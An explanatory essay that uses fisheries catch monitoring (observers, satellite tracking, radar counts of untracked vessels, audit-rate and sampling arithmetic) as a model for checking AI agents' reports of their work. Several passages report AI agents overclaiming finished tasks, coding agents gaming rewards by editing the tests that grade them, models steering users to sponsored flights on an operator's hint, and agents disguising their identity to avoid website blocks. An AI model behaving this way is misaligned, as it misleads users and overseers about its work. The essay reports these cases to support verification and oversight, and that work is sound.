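# What fisheries monitoring teaches about verifying autonomous agents at sea and online

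## How fishing is monitored and how the problem resembles checking AI agents

Fisheries monitoring tracks what fishing vessels catch, where they catch it and what they throw back. Governments need the figures to enforce catch limits, and scientists need them to estimate how many fish remain. Most vessels work out of sight of any official, so much of the information comes from skippers, who know what they caught but may lose money by reporting all of it. Regulators have spent decades developing ways to check these reports.

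People who use AI agents face a newer version of the problem. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using software tools, for example by editing files, searching the web or sending email. When it finishes, it writes a report of what it did for a person who usually wasn't watching. Uncrewed vessels, which are controlled by software or from a remote centre, combine the two problems.

### One trip, from quota to landing

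The groundfish trawl fishery off the US West Coast is a good example because a written rule governs almost every step of a trip. Each quota holder may catch a fixed amount of each species per year. NOAA Fisheries' *West Coast Groundfish Trawl Catch Share Program* describes how the US federal fisheries agency has managed the fleet since 2011. Each January the agency issues "quota pounds" to the people who own shares in the fishery. The owners transfer those pounds to a vessel account, which works much like an online bank account, with the balance showing how much the vessel may still catch.

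Under the US *Code of Federal Regulations*, a vessel whose account is overdrawn for even one species may not start a trip. A vessel must also carry an observer, an independent person who records its catch and conduct, unless it uses cameras instead. The agency trains and certifies observers, and private companies employ them.

At sea, the crew hauls in the net, sorts the catch, and puts what they want in the hold. They throw the rest, called discards, overboard: fish too small to sell, species without a buyer, and species they may not keep, which in this fishery include Pacific halibut. Most discards are dead when they hit the water. Some are also bycatch, animals that nobody set out to catch, including protected species such as dolphins and albatrosses. The observer estimates the weight of each discarded species.

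Back in port, only a licensed buyer may take the fish. A catch monitor must be present for the whole landing to confirm that the buyer sorts and weighs the fish and records them correctly on the official landing record, or "fish ticket". The monitor then reports the figures separately to the agency's databases. Both the landed weight and the observer's discard estimate count against the vessel's quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Northwest Fisheries Science Center Observer Programs* describes how fishers use the two figures to track their quota balance daily. If a vessel exceeds its quota, the owner must cover the deficit within 30 days of the date it is on record.

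Inspectors in port can reweigh a landed fish, but they can't check one that was discarded at sea. Pierre, Andrews and Blyth-Skyrme (2023), in *Supporting information for MSC's evidence requirements*, a guide for people who assess fisheries for a sustainability label, conclude that dockside checks do not work for discards or for captures of protected species unless the law requires vessels to bring these animals back and someone at sea enforces it. The World Economic Forum's *Investigating Global Aquatic Food Loss and Waste* (2024) put the edible seafood and freshwater food lost or wasted in 2021 at 23.8 million tonnes and attributed 35 per cent of it, or about 8.4 million tonnes, to discards.

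### Why a skipper gains by leaving things out

Suppose a vessel has 1,000 pounds of quota left for a species and catches exactly that much, but 200 pounds are too small to sell. The skipper must record in a logbook what the vessel caught, kept and threw back. An honest entry uses up the quota. If the skipper omits the small fish, the vessel still has 200 pounds of quota to fill with fish that sell. The temptation is greater with a scarce species, because exceeding that quota keeps the whole vessel in port, so a few hundred unreported pounds could be worth an entire trip.

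Protected species create a similar problem even without a quota account. *Designing and Implementing Electronic Monitoring Systems for Fisheries* (Fujita, Cusack and colleagues, 2018) notes that when a species is under a hard cap, a fisher who reports many captures may be restricting their own future fishing. Chinook salmon caught in pollock nets off Alaska count towards strict limits, which can affect when the fishery closes, according to Alaska Native News' *Shore-Based Observers Strengthen Catch Accounting in Alaska's Pollock Fishery*. One crew's honest count may therefore help end the season for other crews too.

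A truthful record can also be evidence for a fine. The Environmental Law Institute's *Fisheries Observers* describes a company that took more than its allowance over five years. Observers' reports started an investigation that led to a prosecution.

Fujita and colleagues point out that many fishers report truthfully even when it hurts them. But an honest logbook and one that leaves out some of the catch can look the same to a regulator. Economists call what the fisher knows and the regulator doesn't "private information". They study it with the principal-agent framework, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent, usually a person). *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 legal analysis, applies this framework to AI and treats an agent's access to better or different information as a central problem with both human and AI agents.

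*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that a principal who had all the agent's information could in theory write a contract that gets a self-interested agent to act as the principal wants, so conflicting interests alone do not cause the problem. An agent who shares the principal's aims can still go wrong if the two have different information. For example, a skipper who wants to comply might confuse two species of rockfish. Monitoring reduces the information gap but does not change the price of fish, so the temptation to break the rules stays the same.

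### The tools

Regulators draw on records that the skipper writes and on records that somebody or something else makes.

- The logbook is cheap and can cover every trip. Its weakness is that it depends on the skipper's word.
- In port inspections, dockside monitors identify and weigh the landed catch and compare it with the logbook. A vessel can escape them by landing at another port or when no monitor is on duty.
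- Observers live aboard and see discards and bycatch as they happen. In New Zealand they keep a separate logbook for comparison with the vessel's own data, as the Ministry for Primary Industries' *What fisheries observers do* describes. They are scarce, and crews may fish differently while one is watching. Sharks Pacific's *The Invisible Catch* (2026) puts their presence at 5 per cent of longline vessels in the Pacific.
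- Electronic monitoring uses cameras, position receivers and gear sensors to record fishing for later review. One trip can produce hundreds of hours of video, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Could Artificial Intelligence Make It Easier and Safer to Monitor Fisheries?*
- Position tracking sends a vessel's location to the authorities by satellite at set intervals. Spain's system automatically compares the positions with each vessel's fishing authorisation and reported activity, as Fabra, Freedman and Urrutia (2026), in *Leading Practices in the Collection and Use of E-Data in Fisheries Governance*, report.

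A monitoring tool can fail because of a small detail in its settings. Pierre and colleagues describe a trawler that tows its net for six hours at a time while its tracking unit transmits its position only every seven hours, so whole tows can take place without a recorded position.

Agencies therefore combine tools. In a trial in the Alaska pollock fishery, cameras monitored compliance at sea while observers on shore sampled the landed catch and counted the salmon. The dock count could be trusted only as far as the cameras showed that crews had kept the salmon aboard until landing. NOAA could also compare the shore observers' data with the industry's fish tickets, which proved unreliable for some groups of species, National Fisherman reported.

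### An agent's task and the records it leaves

An agent's task is similar. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". For example, a developer might leave a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads files, edits some of them and runs tests, calling a tool for each step.

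*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's session: the plan the agent writes beforehand, the action log, and the final report it gives the user at the end. The action log contains the agent's tool calls, which the scaffolding records as they happen. Because the agent does not write the log itself, a checker can compare the plan and the report with it.

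An agent's final report can be wrong in ordinary ways. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases a Reddit post by someone whose agent had reported finishing a job across 15 files. The user later found that one of the files had never changed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from experiments that a final report is not a reliable record of what the agent did.

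The main correspondences are these, with the places where each one is loose.

| Fishing | AI agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | AI agent | The agent takes the place of the skipper as well as the vessel, and an operator can run many copies at once |
| Trip | Task | A trip ends in a port where an inspector can wait; a task may end anywhere |
| Logbook | Final report | Regulators prescribe what a logbook contains; an agent's report is usually free text |
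| Camera record | Action log | A camera films whatever is in view; a log holds only the actions that pass through the logged tools |
| Fishing company | AI operator | Either may hold the raw records that a checker needs |

An agent's finished work resembles landed catch, since the user can open the edited file and inspect it. A document the agent never read or a test it skipped is more like discarded fish. It leaves nothing in the finished work to inspect, so the user can discover it only from the log. The AI operator (the person or company that runs the agent and answers for it) has an advantage over a fisheries agency, because a tool call is easy to record, while recording a fish going over the side takes a camera or a person on deck.

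### Two reporting relations

An AI agent's report to its user about a task is easy to confuse with a company's report to a regulator, an auditor or a customer about its agents. In fishing the two kinds of report often overlap, because the skipper's logbook goes to the government and the skipper and the company usually both gain from a low figure. With AI, one report can be honest when the other is not. A company may be entirely open about an agent that overstates its work, or it may conceal accidents even though its agent has always reported honestly.

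Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example of the company's side. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. In March the agent emails an attachment to a press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway has a record of the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on file for the email. The firm's written policy requires an approved permission for each such message, so if the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. The click shows only that the chat interface logged a confirmation under someone's account.

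According to Zhao, nobody can check a claim like the firm's until it names the policy, the scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. The last item matters differently when a user checks an agent and when a regulator checks a company. The action log is independent evidence for a user who doubts the agent's final report, because the agent did not write it, but a regulator who doubts the company would be relying on the company's own document. In the email example, the firm's own staff export the gateway and server logs, and no outsider holds anything that would expose a later change to the agent's log. A regulator would face the same problem with a fishing company that owned the cameras and kept the only copy of the video.

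Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Outsiders are at a disadvantage in any case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that people outside the companies know least about systems used only internally.

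### Where an agent's pull towards good news comes from

A skipper who leaves discards out of reports profits from the omission, but an AI agent has no income or quota, so any tendency to report favourably must have another cause.

Training is one source of misleading reports. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs they want and penalise it for others, but the reward depends on what the evaluator can see. If a report that sounds complete earns the same reward as a report of complete work, training does not favour the second. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding true answers favours honesty, but that an agent that learns how its evaluator makes mistakes may do better by exploiting them with dishonest answers. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents earned reward through shortcuts,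 such as editing the tests that would grade their work. Those agents gamed the task itself and not a report about it, so it is an inference, though a fairly short one, that training can also produce misleading final reports.

The operator's commercial interest is the other source. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. A mild hint from the operator was enough to change what most of the models told the user, though newer models have since replaced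 these, and the study tested recommendations rather than reports of finished work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an agent under such instructions as working partly for the company that deploys it, and treats the user's loss as a breach of the duty of loyalty that human agents owe.

This difference in motive limits how much of fisheries monitoring can apply to AI agents. A skipper who expects an inspection can weigh the fine against the value of the fish. A fine affects an agent only if the operator responds by retraining it, changing its instructions or withdrawing it. Checking a self-report against an independent record should work in much the same way whoever wrote the report. Deterrence and other methods that depend on the skipper's fear of being caught may not work on agents, so each part of the analogy needs its own evidence.

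## Finding every vessel and agent that should be monitored

A regulator needs a list of vessels before it can check a sample of them. Suppose a register lists 1,000 vessels and inspectors pick 100 at random. If 5 of the 100 have underreported their catch, then probably about 5 per cent of the registered fleet has too. But if another 400 vessels fish the same waters without registering, the 5 per cent figure doesn't cover them, because the inspectors could not have picked them. Even if inspectors checked all 1,000 registered vessels, they would still miss the other 400.

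The missing vessels are also unlikely to behave like the visible ones. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on a list of known illegal fishing vessels broadcast their positions publicly in 2020 and 2021, and that about a quarter of the roughly 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour did. A regulator who samples only the visible fleet may therefore find good compliance because many of the worst offenders are not in it.

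### Registers, position reports and public broadcasts

A licence register lists the vessels permitted to fish. For the high seas, regional fisheries organisations keep similar lists, and any vessel fishing for tuna in their waters should be on one. An entry doesn't show whether a vessel is fishing now, and it can go out of date when owners move the vessel to another country's flag. Global Seafood Alliance's *Study synthesizes more than 100 billion GPS positions from 200,000 vessels* says researchers had to combine a decade of tracking data with more than 40 public registries to find out when and where vessels changed flag.

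Two registers can contain conflicting data even about vessels that are on both. The areas of two tuna commissions overlap in one part of the Pacific, and a vessel there needs to register with only one of them. Kroodsma and colleagues found that one commission's 2019 data showed the Korean fleet setting only 36 per cent as many hooks in the overlap as the other's did.

Fisheries authorities track vessels by satellite through a vessel monitoring system (VMS), in which a tamper-resistant unit on board reports location, speed and direction. All five countries that Fabra and colleagues compared require VMS on larger commercial vessels, though their rules differ. New Zealand requires it on every commercial vessel and Spain on vessels of 12 metres or longer, while the Marshall Islands exempt small domestic boats and the United States exempts some fisheries. Governments tend not to share VMS data,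 so a coastal state may have no positions for a foreign vessel fishing just outside its waters.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a public radio broadcast designed to prevent collisions. A transmitter sends the ship's identity and position every few seconds or minutes, and nearby ships, shore stations and satellites can receive them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on ships above 300 gross tonnes that make international voyages. But Kroodsma and colleagues point out that its rule exempts fishing vessels, which leaves their use of AIS to national law. The European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres. Taiwan has required it on vessels over 20 tons since January 2022, apparently without a penalty for switching it off. In 2022, Kroodsma and colleagues knew of no such requirement for Chinese vessels.

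AIS data can therefore be very incomplete. *Habitat selection differs between social and solitary foraging in a wide-ranging seabird*, which used AIS to map trawling, cites a comparison in which AIS captured only a quarter of the fishing time that VMS recorded.

### Why a gap in a signal is a lead and not proof

AIS signals often stop for a while. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems transmissions* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three causes: too many vessels transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the vessel or at the receiver, and a crew switching the transmitter off. Only the last is deliberate, so analysts first try to rule out the other two.

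*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* describes one way of doing this. The researchers discarded gaps in waters where satellites normally receive fewer than ten positions a day, and gaps that began or ended near the coast, where reception passes from shore stations to satellites. Then they applied rules based on how often the device had been transmitting and how good reception was. They chose the rules by testing several versions against a separate set of labelled cases.

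*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of classification to 3.7 billion AIS messages sent by fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019. It found 55,368 suspected switch-offs more than 50 nautical miles from shore, involving over 40 per cent of the vessels there. The gaps hid between 3.2 and 6 per cent of fishing vessel activity. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of each gap, because a transmitter that stays silent for months may be broken or out of use.

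Some of these vessels were breaking the law. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times next to Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. Others probably had lawful reasons for switching off. Off Alaska, US trawlers often went silent on AIS while the authorities could still follow them by VMS, and Welch and colleagues think the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna vessels tended to switch off near areas with pirates. In one case the crew turned off the ship's transmitter but left on another attached to the fishing gear. The gear's signal showed the ship meeting a refrigerated cargo ship to transfer fish, which both vessels had permission to do.

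A few vessels may account for most of the gaps, in which case an agency could investigate them one by one. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes a study of thousands of apparent switch-offs by fishing vessels off West Africa, 73 per cent of which involved 11 ships.

False positions are harder to spot than gaps because the track looks complete. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker. On 5 July, satellite navigation interference from outside the ships made the positions of vessels near an Iranian oil terminal jump in circles for about half an hour. A few hours later, the tanker's track stopped resembling real movement. Early the next morning, a radar satellite passed over the position the tanker was broadcasting and recorded no ship there. Radar should easily detect a vessel that size, so SkyTruth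 concluded that the operators had probably begun to falsify its position.

A vessel's identity can also be false. The *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea, counts the hours in which overlapping tracks for one vessel carry two or more names. The dataset also separates suspected switch-offs from unexplained gaps, so users can decide how much weight to give each.

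Fabra and colleagues find that authorities mostly use AIS to screen vessels and cross-check other data, because AIS lacks the tamper resistance and legal safeguards of VMS. *E-data for fisheries compliance* (Blaha, Fabra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which means checking data against another source, from validation, which means showing that the equipment that produced the data met the required standard. A radar image can verify an AIS track, but a prosecutor may still need validated evidence.

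Monitoring often requires people to go and look at vessels directly. During a two-month operation in the North Pacific in 2026, Canadian-led crews inspected 30 vessels and found 52 violations, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canadian-Led Operation Reveals Scope of Illegal Fishing in North Pacific*. Patrol aircraft surveyed 344 vessels and found 21 violations, including inadequate markings. Inspectors found misreported catch only by boarding vessels.

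### Counting vessels that never broadcast

A vessel without a transmitter never appears in tracking data, so it leaves no gap to investigate. To find it, a regulator needs a source that doesn't depend on the crew's cooperation, and satellite radar is the main one. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal hull usually reflects it much more strongly than the surrounding sea does.

The largest global comparison of radar with AIS is by Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*. They used images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15 per cent of the ocean, where over 75 per cent of industrial activity takes place. Their software marked a possible vessel wherever a pixel was much brighter than its surroundings:

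brightness > local average + *n* × local standard deviation

The detection threshold, *n*, was between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so a pixel had to stand out very strongly. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each object's length. A second network classified each vessel as fishing or not, with about 90 per cent accuracy. It used the vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, rather than a picture of its nets.

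The team next compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. AIS messages rarely arrive at the exact moment an image is taken, so they estimated where each broadcasting vessel was at that time, based on how similar vessels move. They treated a detection without a good match as a vessel that was not publicly tracked.

They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the mix of fishing and other vessels. AIS data alone made fishing activity in Europe and Asia look about equal, but 70 per cent of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia.

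A vessel that is not publicly tracked may still be operating legally. It may report to its government by VMS, be exempt from AIS, or be broadcasting where satellites receive the signal poorly. AIS use also varies a lot by location. Far from shore, 60 to 90 per cent of fishing vessels use it.

The radar count is probably too low. The radar detected more than 95 per cent of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but it missed most vessels under 15 metres. The count also excludes the first kilometre from shore. False detections matter less, since the team estimates their rate at no more than about 2 per cent.

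*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) covers later years, 2022 to 2024, though not the same waters. It found that 67 per cent of fishing vessel detections in those protected areas were untracked, and 80 per cent in areas with the strictest management category. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* adds that the overall share was similar in unprotected waters. It also reports that about two-thirds of the vessels in the EU's protected areas were not publicly tracked, despite the 15-metre rule.

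Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*. In areas that ban industrial fishing, they found on average one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. If only five vessels enter a reserve and four of them are untracked, the untracked share is 80 per cent even though there is very little fishing, so a regulator needs to know both the share and the number.

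Global Fishing Watch says that adding optical satellite images in 2025 tripled its detection capacity and that it now maps the entire industrial fishing fleet. But current monitoring misses most small-scale vessels, which number an estimated two million or more and land about a third of the world's catch, according to the organisation's *A Research Roadmap* (2026). Global Fishing Watch is testing AI agents that look for suspicious movements near marine reserves, and human analysts review every result.

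### How many AI agents are running, and who runs them

There is much less public information about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says there are no clear answers even to basic questions, such as who develops the most important agents and where people use them. It mentions a directory of more than 600 agent products and a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. These are counts of products and companies, but a regulator who wanted to sample agents' work would need to know how many agents are running and what tasks they carry out.

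The Index examines 30 widely used agents. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping those that could act with little supervision, handled general tasks, and either came from a prominent developer or attracted wide public interest. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and invited the developers to correct them. The Index excludes agents that companies use only internally, and it describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025.

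Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents tell users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. They did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose it anyway. Companies that sell agent-building platforms usually leave disclosure to their customers.

The agents also differ in how easily a website can recognise them. Seven publish the internet addresses they use and a stable "user-agent string", a label that a program sends with each request. Six send labels like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

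A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a label. Any program can send a false user-agent string, just as a crew can broadcast a false name over AIS. To support signed requests, the developer publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent's system signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. ChatGPT Agent does this using an existing internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures. The signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but a regulator would need a further identifier to tell one customer's task from another's.

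Staufer and colleagues suggest that websites could combine such checks with lists of approved agents. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems*. Under any such scheme, as with AIS, the operators with the most to hide can leave out identification if it is voluntary.

Some operators have an ordinary commercial reason to leave their agents unlabelled, since websites can block an agent they recognise. Many sites publish a robots.txt file that asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that its assistant acts for a person and so need not follow such restrictions. The internet security company Cloudflare has documented Perplexity programs that used generic labels to avoid blocks, and Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Unlabelled traffic, like a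 gap in a vessel's AIS signal, is therefore a reason to investigate, though the investigator may find only that the operator didn't want its agent blocked.

### What to count when agents can multiply

A fishing vessel has one hull, but an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent at once, and one agent can start others to do parts of its task. On six of the platforms in the Index, an event such as an incoming email can start an agent automatically. If a register lists that agent once, a regulator can't tell from the entry whether it did ten tasks last month or ten million. Uncrewed vessels don't have this problem because they still have hulls to number.

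It can also be unclear who should register an agent. For example, Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business builds on HubSpot's platform as a joint product that neither company fully controls or can fully inspect. The business seems the better choice to register as the operator, because it chose the task and put the agent to work. Its entry would also name the platform and the model.

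A workable register would probably need to list both agents and tasks. Operators would register each agent they deploy, and the system would number every task and record the number of any task that started it. Inspectors could then trace a sub-agent's work back to a responsible company. They would also know the total number of tasks, which they need to calculate the coverage rate, the share of tasks that somebody independently monitors.

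There is no equivalent of satellite radar for finding agents. But almost all the agents in the Index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those companies' usage records could reveal many agents that never registered. The records would be a less convincing check on the companies' own agents, and they would miss agents that use openly available models on an operator's own computers.

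### Comparing a register with an independent source

Kroodsma and colleagues' study of longline vessels, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, is a good model for this comparison. It used AIS as the list and radar as the independent source.

1. Decide on the area, the period and what to count. The researchers used 24 radar images of two fishing grounds, taken between August 2019 and January 2020.
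2. Choose a source that detects listed and unlisted vessels alike and that their operators cannot edit.
3. Match the detections to the list and give doubtful cases as a range. Of 493 radar detections, 391 matched a broadcasting vessel and 102 did not. Ambiguous matches could put the second number anywhere from 99 to 109.
4. Use the listed vessels to measure what the detector misses. AIS showed 529 vessels that were probably inside the images, and radar had missed about a quarter of them, nearly all small. Radar detected 20-metre vessels only about one time in five, so one unmatched detection of that size stands for roughly five vessels. Dividing all 102 by the average detection rate of 74 per cent would give 138 unlisted vessels. Taking size into account, the researchers estimated about 191.
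5. Report the raw and the corrected figures for each area, as in the table below.
6. Check the list for likely explanations. In the Indian Ocean, 38 per cent of registered Taiwanese vessels and 39 per cent of those from the Seychelles did not appear in AIS, so the unmatched vessels may well have belonged to those fleets.
7. Investigate a random selection of the unmatched cases before calling any of them violations.

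| | Indian Ocean | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detections | 320 | 173 |
| Unmatched detections | 88 (28%) | 14 (8%) |
| Estimated vessels not broadcasting | 172 ± 30 | 19 ± 3 |
| Estimated share of fishing vessels not broadcasting | 32–40% | 10–12% |

A company could do the same with its agents by comparing its register with the records of its network gateway, the system through which its computers reach the internet. If the gateway recorded 10,000 agent tasks in a week and 1,200 had no registered number, the company should report that 12 per cent of detected tasks were unmatched. The company could estimate how many tasks the gateway misses by running some registered tasks from staff laptops and home connections and counting how many appear in the records.

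## Deciding how much to check and choosing what to check

Once a regulator has a register to sample from, it must decide how large the sample should be. Checks can discourage misreporting and supply data for estimating the whole fleet's catch. These two purposes require different amounts of checking and sometimes checks on different trips.

### When an honest report pays

Suppose a skipper can gain $2,000 by leaving discards out of the logbook for one trip. The regulator audits a share *p* of trips, and an audit uncovers a false report with probability *d*, so the chance of detection is *pd*. A skipper whom the regulator catches loses the gain, *g*, and pays a penalty, *F*. On average, a false report is worth

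(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *F*

An honest report earns nothing extra, so honesty pays at least as well when

*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With a penalty of $18,000, the right-hand side is 2,000 / 20,000, or 10 per cent. If audits catch only half of the false reports they examine, the regulator has to audit 20 per cent of trips.

| Gain | Penalty | Detection once audited | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
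| $2,000 | $18,000 | 50% | 20% |
| $2,000 | $18,000 | 90% | 11% |
| $2,000 | $38,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $20,000 | $18,000 | 50% | 105%, so no rate is enough |

The last row resembles the West Coast case, in which a few hundred unreported pounds of fish can be worth an entire trip. Deterring the skipper would require a 53 per cent chance of detection, but audits that miss half of all false reports can't exceed 50 per cent even if they cover every trip. The regulator would need better audits or a larger penalty.

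The formula applies only to checks that the skipper can't predict. An observer is visible on deck, so a dishonest skipper can report accurately on that trip and leave out discards on the others. A review of camera footage after the trip is closer to the audit in the formula, because the skipper has to file the logbook before knowing whether anyone will check it.

### When inspectors have incentives too

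So far the audit rate has been fixed. In an inspection game, the inspector also chooses what to do, based on the cost and results of inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to one AI model that does a task and a second that decides whether to audit it.

Suppose an inspection costs $100 and always detects misreporting, and the agency values each detection at $1,000. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least 10 per cent of reports are false. The skipper with $2,000 to gain will misreport only if the chance of inspection is below 10 per cent. If every skipper were honest, the agency would save money by not inspecting, but skippers would then gain by misreporting, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The two sides are in balance only when inspectors check 10 per cent of trips and skippers misreport on 10 per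 cent of them.

Now raise the fine from $18,000 to $38,000. A 5 per cent chance of inspection is enough to make the skipper indifferent, so the inspection rate falls to 5 per cent. But 90 per cent of reports are honest, exactly as before. The reason is that the honest share depends on the inspector's payoffs:

honest share = (value of a catch − cost of an audit) / (value of a catch + extra cost of auditing an honest party)

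The fine doesn't appear in this equation. If each inspection of an honest vessel also cost the agency $200 in complaints, the honest share would fall to 900 / 1,200, or 75 per cent. The fine would enter the equation if the agency kept it, because a heavier fine would then make catching a violator more valuable to the agency.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this balance is generally not stable, so AI models in training may never settle there. The result is more useful as a warning about which way incentives push than as a forecast of compliance.

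The result also depends on inspectors being free to cut back when they find little. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal who announces audit rates in advance and has to keep to them. They prove that in their model a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the principal. A regulator therefore benefits from publishing an audit rate and choosing which trips to check at random. The inspection game applies again if the budget shrinks after a few years of clean reports.

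### What fishers respond to

Surveys of fishers support part of this theory. William Furlong's 1991 study of Canadian fishers, *The Deterrent Effect of Regulatory Enforcement in the Fishery*, found that they responded more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. This is not surprising, because in the formula doubling the chance of detection always deters at least as much as doubling the fine.

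Money alone doesn't explain whether fishers follow the rules. In *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, Dennis King and Jon Sutinen (2010) estimated that the gains from breaking the rules in New England were nearly five times the expected penalties. If fishers had considered only those amounts, almost all of them would have cheated. Yet King and Sutinen estimated that 12 to 24 per cent of the harvest was illegal, which is high but leaves most of the catch legal.

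K. Kuperan and Jon Sutinen offer a likely explanation in *Blue Water Crime* (1998). They surveyed Malaysian fishers about a rule banning trawlers from waters near the shore, and found that deterrence affected compliance, but so did moral views and the perceived legitimacy of the rule. All three studies rely heavily on what people told researchers about illegal behaviour, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

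A monitoring scheme can lose legitimacy by treating honest people as suspects, as New England's first attempt at automated selection shows.

### Choosing which trips to check

At a 2006 workshop, US officials and scientists compared how 24 observer programmes chose vessels. *Report on the National Observer Program Vessel Selection Bias Workshop* (Vølstad and Fogarty, 2006) describes six methods, from observing every trip to ad hoc selection, in which each vessel's chance of being chosen is unknown. The participants judged ad hoc selection the most likely to produce bias. They judged random selection, either from the whole fleet or within groups of similar vessels, the most cost-effective way to limit bias.

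A larger sample generally doesn't fix a biased one. Statisticians measure the total error of an estimate as

mean square error = variance + bias²

Suppose vessels discard an average of 100 pounds per trip, but the trips that observers can join average 80. If discards vary between trips with a standard deviation of 200 pounds, a sample of 100 of these observable trips has a typical error of about 28 pounds. The error falls to about 22 pounds with 400 trips, but it is still about 20 pounds with 10,000 because the sample is missing the vessels that discard more.

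This kind of bias, called a deployment effect, arises because the monitored trips were not a random sample, even if no crew changes its behaviour. Vølstad and Fogarty list ordinary causes, such as operators refusing observers and vessels failing safety rules or having no spare bunk. They add that an ad hoc sample with full cooperation may be no worse than a random sample in which many operators refuse observers.

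The National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) uses stratified random selection in Alaska, dividing trips into groups, or strata, and drawing at random within each. Its *2026 Annual Deployment Plan for Observers and Electronic Monitoring* groups most of the randomly sampled trips by gear, area and whether the vessel carries observers or cameras. An operator enters each planned trip in an online system, which draws a four-digit random number. If the number is at or below the rate for that trip's stratum, the trip is monitored.

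Stratification lets the agency check small groups more heavily. The agency expects only 29 trips in the stratum for Bering Sea trawlers with observers. It plans to monitor about half of them, because a 10 per cent sample would be only three trips. It also spreads its sample so that as many unmonitored trips as possible are similar to a monitored one.

### Why advance notice can spoil a random draw

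An observer needs time to reach the port, so a vessel has to announce its trip beforehand. *The design and performance of an automated observer deployment system* (Palmer, Hersey and colleagues, 2016) describes how New England automated this process in May 2010. Vessels had to give at least 48 hours' notice, and the system told them immediately whether they would have an observer. Some vessels began cancelling selected trips more often than unselected ones, so the trips that sailed with observers were not a random sample, even though the system had selected trips at random.

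In August the agency closed the loophole by requiring any vessel that cancelled a selected trip to take an observer on every later trip until it sailed with one. This worked against evaders, but it also affected small day boats, which declare trips in weekly batches and cancel many in winter because of bad weather. Honest crews ended up carrying observers far more often than the target.

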